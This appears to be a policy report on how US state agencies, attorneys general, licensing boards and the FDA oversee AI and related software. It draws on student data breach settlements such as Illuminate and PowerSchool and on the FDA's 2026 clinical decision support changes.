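# The capacity of state agencies and professional regulators to oversee AI

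## State agencies, licensing boards and accreditors, and what capacity means

In the United States, no single body regulates artificial intelligence (AI), and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Much of the oversight falls to bodies that legislatures and professions created for other work: state insurance departments, motor vehicle agencies, state attorneys general, the boards that license doctors and lawyers, and the private organisations that accredit hospitals. An insurance department that has long checked whether insurers treat claimants fairly, for example, now has to check whether the software they use to sort claims does too. Its ability to do this depends on its regulatory capacity, meaning what a regulator can do in practice, regardless of the powers and duties the law gives it.

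AI law distinguishes the developer, which builds a system, from the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer. Most state and professional bodies have strong authority over deployers, such as insurers, employers and doctors, but much less over developers, which may have no licence or office in the state.

### Who has power over whom

The Constitution lists the federal government's powers and leaves the states a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. The resulting division of labour comes more from history than from design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for sale, but states license the doctors who use them. Federal regulators set safety standards for cars, and states decide who may drive. Congress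 has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945.

Privacy law, which covers much of the data that AI systems use, is layered in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the protection of personal data to federal statutes for particular sectors, state statutes, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection authority over unfair or deceptive practices. Twenty states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws in force by January 2026. Most follow Virginia's pattern, in which the attorney general enforces the law and individuals cannot sue. California has a dedicated privacy agency.

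The main kinds of regulator differ in whom they can reach, how they hear of trouble and what they can do about it.

| Kind of body | Power over | How it learns of trouble | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Products and companies in its field, nationwide | Applications, mandatory reports, inspections, complaints | Refusal of approval, recalls, fines, lawsuits |
| State agency, such as an insurance or motor vehicle department | Companies that need its licence or permit | Filings, examinations, incident reports, complaints | Fines, permit conditions, suspension or loss of the licence |
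| State attorney general | Almost any company that deals with the state's residents | Complaints, news reports, whistleblowers, other states | Lawsuits for injunctions, penalties and refunds; settlements |
| Licensing board | Individual professionals, and some businesses such as pharmacies | Complaints from patients or clients; reports from courts and employers | Reprimand, probation, suspension or loss of the licence |
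| Accreditor | Organisations that seek its approval, such as hospitals | Scheduled visits, self-reports, complaints | Demands for correction, loss of accreditation |
| City | Employers and businesses within its limits | Complaints, local inspections | Civil fines and loss of local permits, within powers the state grants |

Few of these bodies outside the federal government have power over an AI product itself. A medical board, usually made up mostly of physicians, can discipline a physician who relied carelessly on a bad tool, but it cannot act against the tool, which has no licence. To reach the company behind the tool, the board has to argue that the company is engaged in unlicensed practice, meaning work that the law reserves to licence holders. The board may need a prosecutor or the attorney general to pursue that claim. Accreditors get their leverage from governments and insurers that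 make accreditation a condition of payment. They have no public power to fine anyone, but losing accreditation can cost a hospital far more than a fine would.

Attorneys general have the widest reach. The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), describes them as the leading enforcers against AI companies, ahead of federal regulators, and notes that they rely largely on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy statutes that do not mention AI. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), state action ranges from informal inquiries to injunctions, fines and, in some cases, criminal penalties.

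Nearly all of these bodies depend to some degree on complaints, and AI makes complaints less likely because people denied a job or benefit by a model often do not know that one was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in North Carolina through interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and a review of 49 governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its framework expressly creates no enforceable right. An agency that fails to give notice therefore breaches an internal duty that the affected person cannot enforce. The study concerns the state's own systems, not those of private companies, but the same lack of knowledge would hinder any regulator that relies on the public to report problems.

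### The six elements of capacity

Regulatory capacity has six elements, and a body that is strong in five can still fail because it lacks the sixth. Several examples here come from *Government Organizational Structure* (2025), in which Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative body, examined whether the state's attorney general could enforce technology law.

- Authority is the legal power to act against whoever caused the harm. Virginia's office finds that courts frequently dismiss its cases against online platforms at an early stage, under a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post.
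- Information is knowledge of which systems are in use and what they do. California's technology department had to list the state's high-risk automated decision systems; it polled agencies in two emails and reported that there were none, as Singh (2026) recounts in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, although the state's unemployment programme was using an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud.
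- Expertise is the ability to make sense of that information. Colorado's attorney general opened a technology unit in January 2025 and six months later was still recruiting its only technologist.
- Staff and money set how many matters a body can take on. Virginia's consumer privacy unit consists of two lawyers and two other employees.
- Sanctions are penalties that a company has reason to fear. Virginia's privacy law gives a suspected violator 30 days to fix the problem, and if the company does so the attorney general cannot sue.
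- Coordination is the ability to work with other regulators. Virginia's office reports that differences between state laws can slow or complicate joint investigations.

More money would not fix all of these problems. With a larger budget, Virginia could have sent more lawyers to court against the platforms, but judges could still have dismissed the cases. Under the 30-day rule, the state loses the penalty, and the office told JCOTS that the rule also limits its ability to disclose outcomes publicly, so other companies and regulators may never learn what went wrong.

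### How much law there is to enforce

States have legislated on AI quickly. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 46 states during 2025 and 109 more in 29 states by 1 July 2026, while federal officials were trying to stop or limit such laws. The 2026 figure was slightly below the 121 laws counted by the same point in 2025, but it was bound to rise because ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

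Much of this new work falls to existing regulators. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 laws that year on companion chatbots and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI, along with rules on professional licensing and algorithmic pricing.

Totals vary because trackers differ on what counts as an AI law. In *How different states are approaching AI*, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) counted 22 AI measures passed in the 2025 sessions as of 27 June, while Brennen's centre counted 121 four days later. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, counted about 100 measures in 38 states for 2025.

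The laws that matter most to a regulator are those that place duties on companies, and there are far fewer of them. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found only 33, in 12 states, with rules specific to developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research and training, dealt with deepfakes or governed the state's own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* separately counts 27 laws in 14 states that affect private developers and deployers. These counts suggest a modest workload by the end of 2025, but they understate it because attorneys general and insurance departments also apply their older statutes to AI.

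### Who is there to enforce it

Virginia's attorney general has about 585 full-time staff, and fewer than one percent of them work in the four-person privacy unit. The office's stated priorities are violent crime, opioids and protecting older people. Colorado has gone further than most states, and its attorney general's technology unit has five posts: three lawyers, a cybersecurity fellow and a technologist. They too are under one percent of the office's roughly 750 employees, although lawyers elsewhere in the consumer protection section can also lead technology cases.

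JCOTS also proposed a properly staffed unit for Virginia, with eleven posts costing roughly $1.25 million a year including benefits. That is a small sum for a state government. The technologist would earn $110,000, more than most of the unit's lawyers, which suggests that the pay scale itself is an obstacle to hiring people with these skills. Virginia's attorney general, whose office would gain staff, supported expanding, but the head counts do not depend on that support.

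Other states have begun to hire. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) named six that were hiring technical experts for privacy investigations: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. JCOTS adds Massachusetts, and Colorado's vacancy brings the total to eight. Some of these states set aside money for these hires, while others used budgets that litigation had already stretched.

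The hires seem to change what an investigation can find. California's privacy agency used to concentrate on companies' published privacy policies, but in its cases against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, it examined how the firms' systems handled customers' privacy requests. For offices without such staff, *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing someone from the state's digital service team, a university or a volunteer organisation. Four former federal technology officials wrote the guide for financial regulators, insurance commissioners and attorneys general. Borrowed help may get an office through one case, but it seems less likely to sustain the regular inspection of hundreds of companies.

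Legislatures face the same shortage. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, counted 31 states that had set up committees to study AI, a step they link to policymakers' limited technical expertise and resources. Eighteen had published reports, which gave more attention to AI's benefits and covered its risks only briefly.

Broader surveys of state government are consistent with this picture but not conclusive. *Privacy Persevering* (2026), a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, found that 31 states now have a chief privacy officer or an equivalent, up from 17 in 2020. All 28 officers then in post responded. Ninety percent help to set AI policy, but only six states reported a defined privacy budget. Sixty-four percent of the officers named lack of funding as a top challenge, and half named lack of authority. These officers oversee state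 agencies, not companies, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the oversight of private AI. A survey by NEOGOV, which sells personnel software to governments, found that 63 percent of public agencies were short of staff and that 35 percent had more than a tenth of their budgeted positions unfilled. About half said they had difficulty offering competitive salaries.

None of these figures is specific to insurance departments, motor vehicle agencies or licensing boards, and none covers accreditors. There is good evidence of thin technical staffing in the offices of a few attorneys general, but elsewhere it is mostly inferred.

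### What to expect of decentralised oversight

Supporters of state and professional oversight argue that existing regulators already know the fields where AI is used. An insurance examiner knows how insurers handle claims, and a nursing board knows what safe practice looks like on a ward. A new national AI agency would take years to learn this. State bodies also have powers they can use now. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* points to attorneys general and insurance commissioners, existing rules for industries that deploy AI, and the states' own spending, which gives them influence as customers. States can also experiment. Singh argues that shorter legislative cycles, pilot programmes and laws with expiry dates let them correct mistakes sooner, and a bad rule does less damage in one state than nationwide.

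Critics doubt that a small office can oversee a large technology company. Tech Policy Press' *Data Defenders*, an account of how attorneys general protect privacy, concedes that many of their offices lack the staff to enforce the law fully and have little technical talent. A Lawfare article on one state's proposed duties for AI developers argues that an office without enough expert staff cannot enforce a law equally, so its choice of targets may reflect its resources more than the size of the harm. Speed is also a concern. A legislature may act within a session, but many licensing boards are part-time and take months over a single complaint, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

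Industry's main complaint is inconsistency. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, warns that companies operating across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which raise costs and create legal uncertainty. Chatbot rules offer some support for this complaint. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that speaks for startups, notes that Georgia's measure covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, which earlier proposals did not. Hayden replies that the states largely share the same concerns and that so few laws bind companies that "patchwork" is the wrong word. Both views can be right, since legislatures may agree that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager to self-harm and still define "chatbot" in ways that oblige a small company to pay for legal advice in each state.

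Regulators can remove some of the inconsistency themselves. In April 2025 the attorneys general of seven states and California's privacy agency agreed to share information, resources and staff for privacy enforcement. Such agreements let an office without a technologist use another office's, but they cannot give it a legal power that its legislature has withheld.

The case against state oversight is strongest if a capable federal regulator is ready to take over, which is currently doubtful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which it attributes partly to uncompetitive pay, and warns that regulators who rely on companies for expertise get advice shaped by the companies' interests. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements.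 Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* adds that federal agencies face threats to their independence and have limited resources for enforcement, and concludes that the states should continue to lead. But a state privacy unit with two lawyers is still weak even if federal agencies are weak too, and moving its duties to Washington would leave the same shortage of technical staff.

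## Student data privacy laws, 2014 to 2026

American schools store much of their information about children, including grades, disabilities and disciplinary records, in software run by private companies. Since 2014, more than 40 states have passed laws on student data, and they rely on attorneys general, education departments and school districts to carry them out. The laws predate AI chatbots in classrooms but cover the student data that such products use. They are also old enough for there to be a record of how officials have used them.

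### Why states acted

The main federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, binds schools that receive federal education money but does not directly regulate the companies those schools hire. A school may pass records to a vendor without asking parents if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control of how the vendor uses the records.

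Parents cannot sue a school for violating FERPA, the federal student privacy law. Enforcement falls mainly to the federal Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. The department's heaviest penalty is to withdraw a school's federal funds, which it had never done by 2014. Doing so would harm the pupils whose records the department was trying to protect. The department can also bar a school from sharing records with an offending vendor for at least five years, but FERPA gives it no power to fine the vendor.

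By then schools had moved many of their records to vendors' servers, often on the vendors' terms. Researchers at Fordham Law School reported in 2013 that fewer than 7 percent of the district cloud contracts they examined restricted the sale or marketing of student data. In April 2014 inBloom, a non-profit that had raised about $100 million to pool several states' student records in one database, shut down after parents protested. The same month Google stopped scanning students' email in its school software for advertising. Legislatures in dozens of states took up student privacy bills that year.

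### Three designs

California passed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) in September 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2016. The state now calls it the K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA), where K-12 means kindergarten to the end of secondary school. It applies to companies that design and market an online product for schools and know that schools are its main users. These companies must keep student data reasonably secure, and may not sell it, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for non-school purposes. These duties apply whether or not the company has a contract with the school, so the act also covers a free app that a teacher picks. KOPIPA has no penalty of its own, and the attorney general enforces it through California's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

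New York's Education Law 2-d, also from 2014, applies to vendors that receive student data under a written agreement with a school or district. They must follow the district's privacy policy, encrypt the data and report breaches, and they may not use the data for marketing even if parents consent. The law also created a chief privacy officer in the state education department, who can investigate vendors and bar them from student data for up to five years. Detailed regulations followed only in 2020.

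Connecticut combined the two approaches in a law that took effect on 1 October 2016. It places duties directly on online operators, as California's law does, and requires certain terms in the contracts that school boards sign.

The three states also set different security standards, according to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California requires reasonable practices suited to the kind of information, and Connecticut requires practices that meet industry standards. New York requires reasonable safeguards and names encryption specifically. New York's rule is the easiest to enforce, because an investigator can check whether a file was encrypted without arguing over what was reasonable. But none of the three states requires a vendor to obtain a licence or pass a state inspection before selling to schools, so a regulator may know nothing about a vendor's security until it fails.

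### The breach at Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sold software that schools use to track attendance, grades, behaviour and special education. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's settlement with the state, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

In January 2020 and again in February 2021, a security firm working for Illuminate reported that many accounts on an internal server appeared inactive and that many passwords never expired. It rated the risk high and advised the company to delete accounts it no longer needed. Illuminate did not fully follow the advice until after attackers had used the same kind of weakness to breach a separate cloud system.

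On 27 and 28 December 2021, attackers tried five stolen access keys on Illuminate Education's cloud storage. The fifth belonged to an employee who had left years earlier, and it still worked. Over the next eleven days the attackers copied hundreds of database backups, which Illuminate had not encrypted. An automated tool flagged 44 suspicious events between 27 December and 2 January, but nobody at the company reviewed them. The tool could not send alerts to security staff, according to the California Attorney General's *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*, the complaint that accompanied the state's settlement. The company noticed the intrusion only on 8 January 2022, when the attackers began deleting data and the software malfunctioned. Staff shut them out within hours.

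Illuminate first counted about 1.1 million affected students in New York. In 2023, under new owners, it raised the count to about 1.7 million current and former students in some 750 schools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought its own case, alleged that districts with a combined total of more than 380,000 students were not told of the breach for nearly two years. The attackers accessed the data of 10.1 million students nationwide.

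Insurance Journal (2025) reconciles California's two published figures by reporting that the breach affected 3 million students in the state and that the attackers took sensitive information about more than 434,000 of them. In Connecticut, the breach affected 28,610 students in six districts.

### What the three states obtained

California, New York and Connecticut announced their settlements with Illuminate on 6 November 2025, three years and ten months after the company discovered the breach. They were the first enforcement actions under California's KOPIPA, which had been in effect for nine years and ten months, and under Connecticut's student data privacy law, which had been in effect for nine years and one month. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

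The company agreed to pay $5.1 million. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) lists the payment and the number of students affected in each state, which is enough to calculate the amount per student.

| State | Students affected | Payment | Payment per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
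| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |
| All three | about 4.73 million | $5.1 million | $1.08 |

California's figure rises to $7.49 if only the 434,000 Californians whose sensitive data was stolen are counted. The law firm blog Regulatory Oversight describes the money as split in proportion to the number of students affected, but a proportional share for Connecticut would have been about $31,000, roughly a fifth of what it received.

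These sums are small compared with what the law allows. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, $3.25 million is the penalty for 1,300 violations. If a court had counted one violation for each student whose sensitive data the attackers took, the maximum would have exceeded $1 billion. No court was likely to award that much, and a trial would have taken staff time and risked defeat. Still, a vendor comparing the cost of better security with the likely penalty would have found the penalty modest and nearly four years away.

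The security terms may matter more than the money. In New York, Illuminate must:

- limit each employee's access to the data the job requires, and remove access promptly when someone leaves
- encrypt student data, and monitor its systems in a way that alerts security staff
- fix serious vulnerabilities within 30 days of detecting them
- offer new contracts under which it deletes student data within 90 days of their end, with some exceptions
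- obtain an outside security audit within a year, and another in each of the following three years.

Most of these duties last seven years, and Illuminate must pass them on to any buyer of the business. California also required the company to report student data breaches to the state's justice department. Connecticut required it to make all its contracts with the state's school districts comply with the 2016 law.

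The states had to use more than their student privacy laws to build the case. California also accused Illuminate of breaking its medical confidentiality act, arguing that a company that stores the reasons for pupils' special accommodations counts as a health care provider. Wilson Sonsini calls this a novel use of the act. The claim gave the state another way to seek penalties, but Illuminate settled, so no judge has ruled on the theory.

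The federal case was the main public remedy for the roughly 5.4 million affected students who lived in other states. Government Technology's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* reports that the FTC proposed an order in December 2025 and finalised it on 5 June 2026. The order requires outside assessments every two years for ten years, a longer period of oversight than New York's. It does not fine Illuminate for the breach, but the FTC can seek up to $51,744 for each later violation. After public comment, the FTC also barred Illuminate from collecting data that it does not reasonably need to provide its services.

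### College Board and PowerSchool

New York had used Education Law 2-d against a large organisation once before. College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT college entrance exam, offers its tests during the school day under contracts with New York schools. It asked students taking the tests to volunteer details such as their grades and their parents' income, then licensed these to colleges and scholarship programmes for recruiting. It also used student data in its own marketing. The students had agreed to take part, but their consent did not make these uses legal under New York law.

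In February 2024 College Board agreed to pay $750,000 and to stop using data from its school contracts for commercial purposes. The agreement came almost ten years after the legislature adopted the law, which was aimed partly at vendors. According to Wilson Sonsini, the education department's chief privacy officer had issued earlier rulings under the law, but against school districts.

The College Board case concerned a deliberate business practice, which investigators could reconstruct from forms and contracts. Security failures are harder to find in advance and can be very large. In December 2024 a hacker used a subcontractor's account to enter the systems of PowerSchool, which sells record-keeping software to schools. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reports that the breach affected 62.4 million students, 9.5 million teachers,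 and about 6,500 client schools and districts.

Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025 on behalf of more than 880,000 residents. The attorney general alleged that the company advertised top-level security but lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Texas has had a student data law since 2017, but the state brought the case under its general laws on deceptive trade practices and identity theft.

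North Carolina, where the breach affected nearly 4 million people, began with an investigation. The state announced it in February 2025 in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson is Investigating PowerSchool Over Data Breach* (2025), and later served the company with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. Carolina Journal's *NC schools targeted in bitcoin extortion scheme over breach* reported that extortionists threatened North Carolina schools with the stolen data that spring, although PowerSchool had assured its clients that the data no longer existed. Rankiteo's *PowerSchool*, a summary of a local television report, described the investigation as still open in May 2026, with no published findings.

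The state could also put pressure on PowerSchool as a customer. North State Journal's *State extends parts of PowerSchool contract* (2025) reports that the state's education board extended only parts of the contract, for six months, and made any further extension depend on a security clearance. Such a condition can take effect within months, and the state does not have to prove that the company broke a law. But it works only if the customer can do without the product, and a school system cannot easily change its records software mid-year.

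The volume of breaches also limits what one office can do. Companies and public bodies reported a record 2,349 breaches of all kinds to North Carolina in 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Reminds North Carolinians to Protect Their Information* (2026). The department issued that notice, which advised residents on protecting their accounts, after a breach of Canvas, a widely used online classroom system, affected 275 million people. The U.S. Department of Education's FERPA office spoke to Canvas's owner, Instructure, then sent a letter that set out the department's authority under FERPA and thanked the company for a constructive discussion (U.S. Department of Education, 2026).

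### What fell to school districts

State officials generally act after something has gone wrong. About 13,000 school districts handle the routine work of choosing products, reading contracts and telling vendors what to delete, and many have no privacy lawyer or security specialist. A large district may use hundreds of digital products. New York found that Illuminate had kept the data of at least three districts after their contracts ended, which a district would have learned only by asking. Under its settlements, Illuminate must notify New York districts each year that they can have data deleted and must remind California districts to review what it holds, but district staff still have to act on these messages.

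Shared contracts have reduced paperwork. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts, state agencies and vendors, publishes a standard privacy agreement with additions for particular states. After one district negotiates the agreement with a vendor, the vendor can sign an attached offer that extends the same terms to every other district in the state. A small district accepts by signing a page and gets terms it could hardly have won alone, and the vendor avoids hundreds of separate negotiations. In New York, regional education cooperatives also negotiate for their member districts.

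A shared contract does not show whether a vendor will keep its promises or stay in business. In 2023 Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, agreed to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million over five years for Ed, an AI chatbot that would use student records to answer questions from pupils and parents. AllHere's earlier product sent text messages to families about absences. Within three months of Ed's launch in March 2024, AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave for lack of money. The district switched the chatbot off after paying about $3 million.

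A former senior engineer at AllHere told the district's inspector general and reporters that the chatbot had put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it and had sent data to servers abroad, against the district's rules. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the founder had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had taken in about $11,000, and had falsely listed school systems as customers.

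The fraud charges concern what investors were told, so they do not prove that the district was careless. But a district buying a new AI product for children could have asked for audited accounts, called the listed customers and tested where the software sent its data. Student privacy laws require little of this. They regulate what a vendor may do with records and leave the district to judge whether the product works and the company is sound. Los Angeles had far more staff to make those judgments than most districts, yet it still depended on an insider to learn how the system handled data.

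### Compliance without enforcement

Defenders of these laws can reply that the laws work mainly by getting companies to comply without being sued. Most companies have lawyers who read new statutes, and most would rather change a contract than become a test case. If so, nine years without a case in California and Connecticut might mean that vendors were complying.

There is evidence that state privacy laws changed vendors' contracts. In 2013, the Fordham researchers found that contracts placed few limits on the use of student data. Illuminate's later contracts with New York districts promised to encrypt data, automatically close former employees' accounts and destroy data when a contract ended. The encryption clause began "As required by N.Y. Education Law §2-d", so it plainly came from the statute. New York had not yet taken any major action against a vendor under that law. Contracts may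 have changed less in Connecticut, where the settlement required Illuminate to review its agreements with districts and bring them into line with a 2016 law.

The law had put promises into Illuminate's contracts, but the company broke them by leaving backups unencrypted and a former employee's key active. Illuminate had also signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary code run by the Future of Privacy Forum, and advertised this to parents. The Forum removed the company from the pledge in August 2022, more than three years before the states settled, but it too acted only after the breach.

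College Board is a more mixed example of a law changing behaviour without a penalty. It ended the practices at issue between June 2022 and 2023, before it paid anything. But the practices had continued for about eight years after the law passed and at least two years after the detailed regulations, and by then College Board may have been responding to the state's investigation.

Cases like these cannot show how common compliance is, because a vendor that quietly improved its security would never appear in one. A fair test would compare vendors' security before and after the laws, or between states with strict and weak laws, but regulators have not collected the data. The cases suggest that an unenforced law works better when outsiders can see whether companies comply. A parent can notice an advertisement, and a district's lawyer can read a contract, but neither can tell whether a company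 has closed an old account.

It is too early to say whether the Illuminate settlement has made other vendors more careful. The PowerSchool breach came before the settlement. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a theft in October 2026 from ETS, which manages California's state tests, but a breach alone does not prove that a company neglected its security. Illuminate had to obtain its first outside audit by 29 October 2026 and send New York the report within two weeks of its completion. Education Law 2-d requires no such routine report to the state from vendors that have not had a breach.

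## How the FDA oversees medical software

The FDA can keep a medical product off the market until its maker produces evidence that it is safe and works, whereas state officials usually deal with a student data company after something has gone wrong. The agency employs engineers, statisticians and doctors to judge that evidence, and fees from manufacturers pay for part of the work.

Much of the software that doctors use never goes through FDA review. Congress has excluded some of it from the agency's authority, and the FDA has chosen not to regulate some that it could. The agency also does not supervise how doctors and hospitals use the products they buy.

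### When software is a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device by its purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, according to the definition reproduced in FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Whether software is a device therefore depends partly on what its maker claims it does. An app that tracks heart rate to help a runner pace a workout is generally not a device, but the same app sold to detect an irregular heart rhythm is one.

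A software company works through the question in roughly this order:

1. Does the software have a medical purpose? If not, the FDA has no authority over it as a device.
2. Has Congress excluded this function? The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition, including administrative tools, general wellness products, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide on a patient's care.
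3. If the software is still a device, does the FDA enforce the rules for it? The agency uses what it calls enforcement discretion to leave some lower-risk devices alone.

The company is the first to judge whether its product is exempt. If it concludes that the product is, it does not have to tell the FDA that the product exists.

Decision support escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out:

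- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

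A program that looks for strokes on brain scans fails the first condition. A program that warns a doctor about a harmful drug interaction, and cites the guideline, can meet all four. The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet, because a doctor can look up a guideline but cannot retrace how a model drew a prediction from hundreds of variables.

### The changes of January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. It classified software as a device if the software gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Critics argued that these limits had little basis in the statute. The critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

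The FDA relaxed both limits on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that software giving a single recommendation still fails the third condition. But the FDA will not enforce its device requirements against that software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the agency did not define that phrase. Because the FDA used enforcement discretion instead of reinterpreting the statute, it can reverse the policy without Congress.

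The FDA's examples draw fine distinctions between risk scores. The agency will not require review of a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A tool that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours still needs review, as does one that uses genetic variants with no established relevance. The agency did not say how far ahead a tool must predict to avoid review. It also now accepts a more general description of how the software reaches its recommendations, which protects trade secrets but gives the doctor less to check.

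On the same day, the FDA widened its exemption for wellness products. It had warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, that estimating blood pressure was inherently a diagnostic function. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wearable may estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose if its maker sells it solely for wellness and it meets several other conditions. The device may suggest that the user see a doctor but may not call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people.

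The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They welcome much of the new clarity but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores that nobody has properly validated. A day later, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

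### Routes to market

Software that remains a device falls into one of three classes according to the controls it needs. Class I devices need only general controls, such as rules on labelling. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type, and class III devices need full approval before sale. Most AI devices that the FDA reviews take one of three routes to market. The counts below come from Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

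| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show | AI-enabled devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | That the new device is as safe and effective as the older one | 1,553 |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind and of low to moderate risk | That general or special controls can make it reasonably safe and effective | 40 |
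| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 |

The FDA has listed 1,614 AI medical devices, 1,230 of them for radiology. The agency authorised 335 of the listed devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. The list understates how much AI is in use, partly because it excludes exempt software. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* quotes the FDA's caution that the list "is not a comprehensive resource".

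The 510(k) route is quick because the reviewer compares a new device with an older one instead of assessing it from scratch. But the older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. A company can then show that its product matches the older one without anyone having tested whether either helps patients.

### Updating a device after clearance

Medical device law is designed for products that stay much the same after sale. A company must normally make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for an AI developer that wants to retrain its model every few months. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by explicitly authorizing the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes its changes in advance.

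The plan has three parts. The company first lists the modifications it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, the results the new version must achieve, and how it will tell users about the changes. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and hospitals begin to buy a new make of scanner. Under an authorised plan, the company could retrain the model on images from the new scanner, test it on scans held back from training, and record the results. If the software still caught the required share of strokes, the company could release the update without a new clearance. If the test failed, it could not release that version under the plan. It also could not use the plan to add tumour detection,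 because that would change what the device is for.

Reviewing a company's plan for updating its software spares the FDA from reviewing every routine update and gives it a say over the method. But the agency doesn't review each new model, so it relies on the company to run the planned tests honestly and on later inspections to catch any company that does not.

### The attempt to certify companies

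In July 2017, the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to explore a more radical change, in which it would assess the company and rely less on reviewing each product. A developer that showed a strong record of quality and safety would get a shorter review for its software, or no review for some products, and would monitor how its products performed after sale.

The nine participants were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA limited participation to nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

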